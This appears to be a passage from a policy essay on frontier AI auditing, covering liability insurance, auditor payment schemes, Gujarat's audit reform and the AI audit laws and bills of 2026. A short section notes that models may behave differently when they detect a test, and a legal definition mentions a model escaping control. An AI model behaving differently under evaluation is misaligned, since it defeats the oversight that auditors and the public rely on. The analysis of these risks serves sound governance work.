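Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to look carefully. Suppose it covers damages of $500 million. If the developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing them in a year, the insurer expects to pay $500,000, but if the chance is 1 per cent, it expects to pay $5 million. It could therefore justify spending a good deal to find out which is true, and it would charge a careless developer a higher premium or refuse to cover it.

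However, Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. If victims cannot win damages, the insurer has no more reason than a lax auditor to worry about harm to them.

Insurers may also decline to take on this role. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that most carriers have decided, for now, that they cannot insure AI liability. Those that do offer cover lack independent evaluations of the models. Another difficulty, described in *The coverage gap*, is that many businesses rely on models from the same few developers, so one fault could produce claims from all those businesses at once. Insurers normally count on their customers' accidents being largely unrelated.

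Insurers have also struggled with cyber attacks. According to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, they had little reliable data on how often attacks happened or what they cost, which made it hard to help customers reduce the risk. Some losses are also too large to insure. In AXRP's 2024 interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil himself says that no plausible policy could cover an accident that killed a million people.

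If the law requires insurance and nobody sells it, the law becomes a ban. Oil tankers show how powerful such a requirement can be. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, nearly all major oil ports require proof of insurance, and Iran's exports plummeted when tankers carrying its oil could not get it. A ban on AI development would not show which developers are careful, though supporters of a pause might welcome it.

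Defenders of insurance have suggested ways to raise more money, though still a limited amount, to cover the largest losses. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory disaster programme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, priced by risk, and recommends linking the fee to the effective computing power used. This would raise money in advance, but a fee based only on computing power would not reward developers for safety work. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors can lose their money if a defined disaster occurs.

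Insurers might also pay for shared safety research that no single developer would fund. An insurer that covers most of the industry would save on claims from every developer, as another post from the Institute for Law & AI explains.

Insurance would probably not eliminate auditors, since underwriters say they need independent evaluations, but it would make insurers the ones who hire them. An auditor who passed an unsafe model would cost the insurer money, so leniency would no longer win her repeat business.

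### Paying auditors when they find nothing

A government could also pay auditors directly to be thorough, but it may not be able to tell a good auditor from a poor one. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024, *Journal of Physics: Complexity*) uses a mathematical model to examine which payments would work in that case.

In the model, each auditor first decides whether to be thorough or lax. Being thorough lowers her payoff by 1 and gives her a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe developer. Being lax doesn't lower her payoff, but she catches nobody. Developers see which kind of auditor they have and then decide whether to work safely. Skipping safety work helps them reach the market first but risks a disaster.

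One scheme, which Bova et al. call an adversarial incentive, pays the auditor a bounty for every unsafe developer she catches. It looks economical because the government pays only for results. The other, a vigilant incentive, pays every auditor but takes the money back from any who miss an unsafe developer. The table shows what an auditor earns when the payment is 1.2 and developers work safely only if their auditor is thorough.

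| Scheme | Thorough auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe developer caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment withdrawn after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

Paying auditors a bounty for catching unsafe developers fails because thorough auditing deters developers from working unsafely, which leaves nobody to catch. Thorough auditors then lose money and become lax, and developers become unsafe again. Raising the bounty does not help. Bova et al. add that auditors might invent or exaggerate problems to collect the bounty.

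The second scheme pays the auditor for deterring unsafe work. In general, thoroughness pays if

*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²),

where *g* is the payment, *r*ₗ and *r*ₕ are the profits of a lax and a thorough auditor without it, and *p*ₗ is the chance that a lax auditor catches an unsafe developer. (The square apparently reflects two competing developers, both of whom she must catch to keep the payment.) With the numbers above, any payment over 1 is enough. If a lax auditor caught unsafe developers half the time, it would have to exceed 1.33.

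Even this scheme does not keep every auditor thorough. In Bova et al.'s model, auditors and developers copy whoever is doing well, and sometimes the developers all end up consistently working safely. Lax auditors then keep their payments, as thorough ones do, but save the cost of the tests, so auditing becomes less thorough until unsafe work returns.

The result depends heavily on the government finding out about misses. If it discovers only a fraction *m* of them, a lax auditor keeps her payment the rest of the time, and she gains from being thorough only if *g* exceeds 1/*m*. If the government discovers one miss in ten, it must pay more than 10 instead of more than 1. For rare failures it would need something like Gujarat's back-checks, since waiting for accidents would reveal very little. Gujarat's accuracy pay also fits the model's advice because an auditor earned the bonus by matching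 the back-check, whether the plant was clean or dirty.

Bova et al. also assume that every developer must use an auditor and that developers can see how thorough she is. They do not model bribes or collusion, although they expect developers would pay more for a favourable auditor if they could. Their main results use 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The payments work less well with about ten companies, which is a problem because few companies build the most advanced models.

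Bova et al. compared a market of private auditors with a public regulator that was always thorough and equally good at detecting unsafe work. The regulator prevented more unsafe work but also slowed developers when the risk was too low to justify it. Private auditors avoided this overregulation because they stopped being thorough when it did not pay. This advantage matters less when AI could seriously harm outsiders, since they find that overregulation is then no longer an important concern.

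### Do an auditor's own feelings matter?

The experiments on sellers showed that people differ in how much they care about a buyer, and that this matters most when they have no financial reason to choose either way. An auditor who is randomly assigned and paid a flat fee is in much the same position, because she earns the same whatever she reports.

Let *H* be the harm that a false pass would cause to other people, and let *a* be the value she puts on avoiding a dollar of it. She now hides a problem only if

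*R* > *q* × *P* + *a* × *H*.

If *R* is $1 million, the expected penalty is $500,000 and the harm is $10 million, the auditor reports the problem as long as she values a stranger's dollar at more than five cents. But she may also care about her client, which would make her less likely to report. After months in a developer's office, she may feel more for the staff whose release she would delay than for people she will never meet.

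Gujarat's audit reform provides some evidence on auditors' motives. Several audit firms worked under the old and reformed systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system. The reform therefore did not work only by attracting more honest firms. Reports were already less favourable to the plants in the first year, before the reform explicitly rewarded accuracy. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend.

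Conscience could explain part of the first-year change, but so could fear of losing the work, since auditors knew about the back-checks. The second-year jump suggests that money still mattered to many of them. That jump is weaker evidence than the main comparison because accuracy pay started at the same time for every auditor under the reform.

An auditor's conscience also matters less when the developer chooses her. Suppose half of all auditors would report a serious problem even if doing so lost them money. A developer with something to hide has an incentive to search for an auditor from the other half, and needs to find only one. With random assignment, it would get a conscientious auditor half the time. The true share could be much higher or lower, because the Gujarat study measured what auditors reported, not how much they cared about the people downstream.

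## What the audit mandates of 2026 verify

Even an honest auditor can confirm only what she examines, and the rules of 2026 would have auditors examine very different things. "Passed an audit" could therefore mean that a developer's system is safe, or only that the developer did what it said it would do.

### Four things an audit can confirm

Suppose a developer's safety plan promises that, before each release, its staff will test whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and will restrict the model if it helps too much. An auditor could confirm that:

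- the developer followed its own plan, so it ran the tests and applied the restrictions when the results called for them;
- the plan meets an outside standard, meaning that somebody other than the developer decided what a good plan contains;
- the system passed stated tests, for example because one version of the model refused to help in 990 of 1,000 attempts;
- the use is acceptably safe, because the risk that remains after all the safeguards is low enough.

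A developer can follow a weak plan exactly. A plan that meets a demanding standard can still produce a model that fails its tests, and a model that passes every test can still be dangerous in a use that nobody tested. Only the judgement that a use is acceptably safe comes close to verifying outcomes, and even that is a forecast. In the theory of credence goods, checks on plans and tests resemble verifiability, while a judgement of acceptable safety is closer to liability, which requires quality to be good enough.

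### The rules in December 2026

The table shows where three sets of state rules, one European law, one federal bill and one voluntary agreement fall on this scale. The American rules concern the most capable models, called "frontier" models. Illinois defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What the auditor checks | Who picks the auditor | From when |
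|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Whether the developer followed its own plan | The developer | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813, AB 1405 and Order N-9-26 | Auditors; no developer has to buy an audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | The developer | Auditors must register by 1 January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, which report on themselves | No audit | Nobody | 1 January 2027 |
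| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, when the European Commission decides to evaluate one | Compliance with the Act, or the risks of a model | The Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Whether the developer followed its own plan, which must meet federal minimum requirements | The developer | One year after enactment |
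| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Whether safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable | The developer, from a list of licensed organisations | One year after the first suitable licence |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls | No legal rule | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary |

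Only the Illinois law obliges developers to undergo a regular audit.

### Illinois checks a developer against its own plan

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It covers, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The developer must then hire a third party every year to conduct "an independent audit of compliance" with the statute's section on frameworks (statute quoted in DLA Piper, 2026).

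The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The law lists the topics a plan must cover but leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the developer. Suppose one developer promises 1,000 hours of expert testing and does 900, while a rival promises 100 hours and does all of them. The rival gets a clean audit despite testing far less, while the first developer must explain a deviation and may be fined. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and failing to follow one's own plan counts as a violation. Developers' lawyers will therefore prefer modest promises, though how strongly depends on the size of the penalty. For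 a company with revenue of $500 million, the first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A fine that small does little to discourage ambitious promises, or to make developers keep them once they become expensive.

A developer can also change its plan, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This rule would have allowed Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause, since Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons.

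The audit does prevent a developer from quietly breaking the promises in its plan. For example, if a developer avoided declaring that a model had crossed a threshold set in its plan, an Illinois auditor could find this out and would have to report any material deviation. Neither buyers nor the public can check this today.

It is less clear who will do the auditing. The law requires competence in frontier safety and bars any financial interest between auditor and developer, but it sets up no licence or disciplinary board. James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company and so have a stake in the answer, argued in The Korea Times that no existing profession fits the role. Accounting firms can audit a company against a set of controls but would have to add expertise in frontier models. Specialist laboratories have that expertise, but they test systems instead of attesting to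 compliance, and many have research relationships with developers. The Malackowskis think the law forbids those relationships. That reading may be too strict, because a research partnership need not give either side a financial interest in the other.

### California regulates the auditors

California addressed the problem that Illinois left open. According to an article on Mondaq, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. From 2029, AB 1405 bars auditors from selling AI audits that assess whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law, unless they register. An auditor may not evaluate her own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the client within the past 12 months. She must disclose the limitations of her report and whether the client followed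 its internal safety standards.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the "independent verification organisation", for auditors who convince a state agency that they can assess AI risks. It also gives developers a reason to buy such an audit even if their customers would never read it. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, having had the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This incentive depends on victims being able to sue, and it rewards rigorous audits only if courts consider audit quality, because otherwise a lenient audit would help the defence just as much.

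Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 of 18 September brought some deadlines forward, and the state must now publish its criteria for the higher tier by 1 May 2027. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether auditors should work on site at frontier developers and verify their safety plans and risk assessments. Neither of the new laws requires this, and such a requirement would make California's rules stricter than Illinois's.

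California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, relies on developers to publish their plans and report incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, but also calls for California to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models. New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53, and neither law requires an audit. Publication alone helps buyers a little, because a false statement is riskier for a developer once it is on record, but nobody outside the company has to check whether the statements are true.

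### Governments that test models themselves

The EU AI Act also leaves much of the work to developers, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes. But Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can do this when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it complies, or to investigate serious risks across the Union. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code, and can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. This is the strongest power in the table, and the developer does not choose the examiner. However, the Commission decides when to use it, so a developer may never face an evaluation.

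President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs US agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A bill introduced on 10 November would make reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to test whether a model can help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. The bill is the nearest American proposal to the staged approval that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, although its reviews would cover a few dangerous capabilities rather than the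 whole range of harm.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than any of these. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with the president in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls and an external auditor. No court can enforce it, so a company could dismiss its auditor at any time.

### A bill that would judge whether safeguards are adequate

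The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, goes furthest towards judging outcomes. Large developers would need a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, except that the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for their plans. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess at least every six months whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This assessment would cover internal use of models as well as public releases.

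The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model can pass even if it lacks safeguards that are worth their cost. For example, a model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected loss is only $10 billion. If a $100 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, it would save $5 billion on average. An efficient rule would require that safeguard, but the bill's definition treats the risk as acceptable without it. The Commerce Department's minimum requirements could close some of this gap. The test also depends on an estimate of the benefits, and much of the evidence for that estimate will come from the developer.

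A bad assessment would not automatically stop a release. The licensed organisation would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to obtain an assessment, withholding information or misreporting its response. The bill sets no such fine for leaving problems uncorrected, although regulations may require corrections in some circumstances. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

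The organisations would be almost immune from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Their main risk would be losing their licence, which could happen if a model they approved fell short and they had not reported the problem. This penalty resembles the withdrawal of payment after a miss in Bova et al.'s model. The government could also order a new assessment to check an earlier one, similar to the engineers' checks in Gujarat, but the bill does not require it to do so regularly.

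The bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 has not become law. OpenAI supports its independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new audit duties. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws in force, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had not been published.

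Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January, a member will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees interest from both parties but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

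### How much an auditor takes on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves. An auditor who interviews the developer's staff and reruns its tests deserves much more confidence than one who reads the developer's summary of those tests, even if both are checking the same promise.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What she can conclude | Status |
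|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the developer | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the developer's own statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, with checks on the full range of relevant systems and processes | Greater confidence about the whole company | Not yet feasible |
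| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to expose a developer that is trying to deceive her | No deception serious enough to change the result | Not yet feasible |

Most outside assessments fall short of AAL-1 because they use only public information and publicly available products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the results are published. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI, so even their minimum would improve on current practice. Several contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but hardly a reason to doubt their admission that the two highest levels are out of reach.

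The access they want includes a model's internals, interviews with staff and records of how the developer divides its computing power. An auditor could use those records to check whether the computers set aside for safety tests actually ran them.

The FRONTIER Act would entitle auditors to all the records, systems and personnel they reasonably need, which looks closer to AAL-2 than to current practice. Access to people may matter most. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which few organisations could supply.

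### What tests leave out

An auditor with perfect access would still face the limits of testing. If she sees no failure in 3,000 random trials, she can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks of that kind. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000, she needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. These figures hold only if the trials resemble real use, so they do not cover deliberate misuse.

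Tests also become less informative as models improve. If the hardest task in a test takes a skilled person one day, a model that completes every task gets the same score whether it can do a week's work or a year's. An auditor who wants to show that the model *lacks* a dangerous ability then has no evidence either way. Under the FRONTIER Act, obsolete methods are a ground for revoking an organisation's licence, but someone still has to develop better ones. Krywko points out that the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

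Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use. An auditor could sample ordinary use instead, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research laboratory Transluce, objects that this would not reveal new problems before they happen.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold. An annual audit like the one in Illinois is much better suited to checking a developer's management, which changes slowly, than its models, since the developer may release several between audits.

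### What the mandates do for buyers

The hospital in the first section wanted to know whether the developer had tested its system thoroughly against rare failures. It would not learn this from an audit under any of the American mandates. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to create a weapon, commits a serious crime without human oversight or escapes control. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same definition. A system that invents allergies in patients' notes falls outside these definitions, even if it harms 60 people. The hospital and the developer would therefore still miss out on the $60,000 gain after a flawless Illinois audit.

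The audit might help the hospital indirectly. A developer that makes demanding promises about catastrophic risk, and keeps them even when nobody would notice a breach, is probably more careful about other things too. But this is a guess about the developer's character, and a developer that is careful about weapons could still be careless about medical notes.

Even within the area they cover, the mandates meet little of what the economic argument requires. The argument needs audits to stop false billing. Checking a developer against its plan partly does this, because the developer can no longer safely advertise a test programme it never ran. Strictly, the argument requires an auditor who can rule out deception, which is AAL-4. A weaker audit still makes lying riskier, and the mandates would probably achieve that much.

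No rule in the table deals with prices or costs, so none makes equal mark-ups more likely or helps buyers recognise them. This matters mainly when a supplier tailors safeguards to one clinic. But the Illinois audit covers the developer of the underlying model, and the law will usually not cover the firm that adapts the model for the clinic.

An audit against a plan also leaves the seller's motives as important as before, because she can still choose what is convenient wherever the plan gives her a choice. An adequacy test like the FRONTIER Act's depends less on her goodwill because an outsider decides whether the result is good enough. Buyers can read the published summaries, but these contain little about the quality they are paying for.

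The mandates are better suited to protecting people outside the sale, and their definitions of catastrophe suggest that this is their purpose. But protecting those people takes an enforced standard as well as a published report. Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own plan but not for having a weak one. The FRONTIER Act would have an outsider judge the safeguards, but it reserves its strongest remedy for imminent danger. If the Commission uses its power to restrict or withdraw a model, that would come closest to enforcing a standard.

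### No results before 2028

This section is based only on legal texts, because as of December 2026 no developer has gone through a mandatory audit under any of the American rules. The first Illinois audits cannot begin until 2028, so there are no data on whether developers become safer, auditors report truthfully or buyers pay attention.

Even then, good evidence may be slow to arrive. From 2029 Illinois will publish yearly figures on serious safety incidents, but a rise could mean models had become more dangerous or companies had become better at noticing incidents. The law will also cover every large developer at once, leaving no unaudited group for comparison. Illinois could still learn something about its auditors, if not about safety itself, by picking some audits at random each year and paying a second team to repeat them, as in Gujarat.
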